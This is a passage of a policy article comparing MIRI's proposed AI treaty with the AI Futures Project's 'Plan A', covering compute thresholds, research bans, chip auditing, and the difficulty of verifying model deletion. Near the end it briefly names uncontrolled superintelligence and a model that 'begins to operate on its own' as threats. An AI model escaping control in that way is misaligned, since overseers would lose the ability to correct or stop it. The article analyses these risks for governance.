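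Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, governments would have to lower the size limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate, from sixteen chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers consider both impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or two years of progress.

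They think enforcement is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, so a ban would stop many of them without any surveillance. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center did in the 1990s to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists from selling their skills.

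The legal objections are serious, at least in the United States. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government tried to stop a magazine from publishing such information in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech. Scher and colleagues also cite the export controls on cryptography that lasted until 1996. Those controls did restrict companies, but the government failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

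A second objection, which Scher and colleagues concede, is that a few researchers with ordinary computers could make progress on an unusual approach to AI without attracting attention. Barnett points out that governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programs, even if they have nothing to hide.

Interviews are of no use if AI systems do the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, and that a country could therefore let people use them freely. METR found that AI systems doing research probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that existing models can now contribute more. If so, the treaty would have to control not only the training of new models but also the use of the strongest existing ones, which its drafters hoped to avoid.

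### Plan A: publish the algorithms

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a different agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. Vice President JD Vance read that scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is also a scenario, but the group recommends it. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

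Under Plan A, two countries first take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centers that both countries can audit. Companies then continue to train new models below a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause the increases when models are roughly as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work on safety. This summary comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan.

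Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would make almost all AI research public as it happens. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides data centers into those that serve customers and those that do research. Anyone could request algorithms, code and records of experiments from the research centers, or rent chips there to run their own experiments, but the model weights and some of the training data would stay inside the centers.

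The main reason to publish AI research is to improve regulation. If research is secret, officials who must decide whether a new method is safe can consult few experts besides employees of the companies they regulate. Publication would also remove much of the reason to race, because a company gains little from an invention that its competitors see immediately. Outsiders could check whether a developer had trained a model to serve somebody's hidden agenda. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also supports the idea: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

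The drawback of publication is that secret projects could read the research too. The plan's writers guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects if all research were published. Their estimate falls to 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors published edited reports, and to 14 percent if the researchers could not leave. They stress that they are not security experts. If they are roughly right, partial secrecy gains little, because people remember what they have learned. The writers also consider badly designed regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

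Plan A tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs, with few new algorithms. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Additional research for Plan A* says that secret projects get new algorithms but not chips. The plan would still allow far more chips to be made. *Plan A by AI 2040*, another discussion of the proposal, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in chip production and an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy the other's newer chips if the deal collapsed, in part through built-in kill switches.

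| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Banned above 10^24 operations | Allowed to grow, up to an agreed level of capability |
| Research on algorithms | Largely banned | Public, with limits on its pace |
| Chips | Every cluster above 16 registered | Nearly all in jointly audited data centers |
| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe, possibly decades | Until about 2040 |

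Astral Codex Ten says the plan can work only for a limited time, partly because treaties don't last. The Iran nuclear deal, for example, survived barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But training keeps getting cheaper, and once universities own enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, no agreement of this kind can work, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines.

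For sixteen chips to stay below today's 10^26-operation capability for ten years, Plan A's limits on research must keep the compute needed for that capability from falling 1.9-fold or more a year. The measured rates of decline are well above this, and Plan A has to slow them while making every improvement public. A newly published training method might also make models whose weights are already public more dangerous, and nobody could withdraw either the method or the weights.

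### How readers took Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations made some people doubt both kinds of agreement. On December 5, the day after the disclosure, backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. As backslashN understood Plan A, publishing algorithms was safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. It now seemed that unmonitored clusters would soon be dangerous, or perhaps already were.

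A reply by 2001zhaozhao concluded more narrowly that the pause could not last as long, because secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed. Frontier models apparently take less compute than people thought, and better algorithms may be easier to find.

Vladimir Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that reproducing Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If he is right, the strongest models still require about 500 times the compute that sixteen chips can provide in a year, and the calculation above applies to them almost unchanged. But his earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus models was probably about four times too high.

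The disclosure hurts the two proposals in different ways. MIRI's ban at 10^24 operations is still far below Nesov's new estimate of 7 × 10^25 for Opus 4, though the margin is smaller than under his old estimate. Plan A never assumed that secret projects would lack the chips for a single run. A participant in the LessWrong discussion cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project, before accounting for the chance of detection. If the project could use all those chips together, they could perform almost 5 × 10^27 operations in ninety days. 2001zhaozhao's second possibility, that good algorithms are easy to find, is more worrying for Plan A because the plan depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

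### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's treaty, asks which developments would take away a government's ability to restrain AI if it later wanted to. He rates each by how hard it would be to reverse:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Owners evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing or new chips | Training keeps getting cheaper |
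| States refuse inspections | Training spreads across many sites | A new approach needs far less compute |
| Nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Limits on research fail | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| AI companies gain too much political influence | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes | Somebody releases one, or it begins to operate on its own |

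Everything in the last column involves knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips are physical objects, so a government that lost track of them could in principle find them again, though Barnett thinks very wide distribution might also be permanent.

He argues for controlling training instead of use because a government would have fewer places to watch. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. They would need either to recognize forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or to make sure each cluster ran only approved models. If the model could do AI research, its users might also find ways to train models with less compute, without doing a large training run themselves.

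Deleting the model would not solve this. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a missile and count the ones that remain, but after watching a developer erase a model, they cannot tell whether other copies exist. A copy can fit on a single hard drive and be kept anywhere, and ordinary training leaves many behind. Even perfect training records would not rule out a copy made by someone with access to the hardware, and the developer has the best access. A government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

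He recommends acting early because nobody will know when it has become too late. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips are too many, or recognize in advance which model will be able to improve its successors. The measures he wants now are fairly modest: track chips, keep their production concentrated in a few companies and countries, develop monitoring hardware, require AI companies to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China. He would also encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. Renting can hide who is using a chip, as the American rule on overseas data centers shows, but it keeps the chip in a large building that inspectors can find.

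This argument is strongest for the least burdensome measures, which would be useful even if governments never decided to halt anything. It is much weaker for banning research today, because a ban would impose its full burden immediately. Barnett doesn't list a ban among his current recommendations.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Others accept that capabilities will spread and want governments to use the time before that happens. Pilz, Heim and Brown supported this approach, arguing that dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the largest developers. Fist, Khan and colleagues include it in a wider program in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, are not convinced that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate it badly. They worry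 that a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centers.

They therefore look for policies that would be worthwhile even if AI never speeds up its own development. Some would help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. Others would extend the American lead over China, to gain time for managing the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. If research by AI systems crossed an agreed danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources into making that research safer or into spreading the benefits of existing models. They also want companies to publish more about the science of AI, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Unlike Plan A, they would not require this by law and would keep the latest breakthroughs private.

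Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks are much cheaper than any defense, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Software makers might one day repair every important system, but AI could learn to attack those systems before then. The attacks on newly repaired Firefox flaws that Epoch AI reported in October support this. However, open-weight models lag in hacking, so defenders still have a few months to prepare.

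The two sides are also preparing for different dangers. Stronger defenses make sense against criminals or terrorists who obtain a capable model, because each attack they stop or weaken is a gain. MIRI mainly fears a superintelligence that nobody controls, which it expects could invent weapons no defender had prepared for. Whether someone will accept very large sacrifices to prevent this depends on how likely they think it is. Both groups nevertheless recommend diplomacy with China and research into verification, which Fist and colleagues want in place so that governments could still reach an agreement later.
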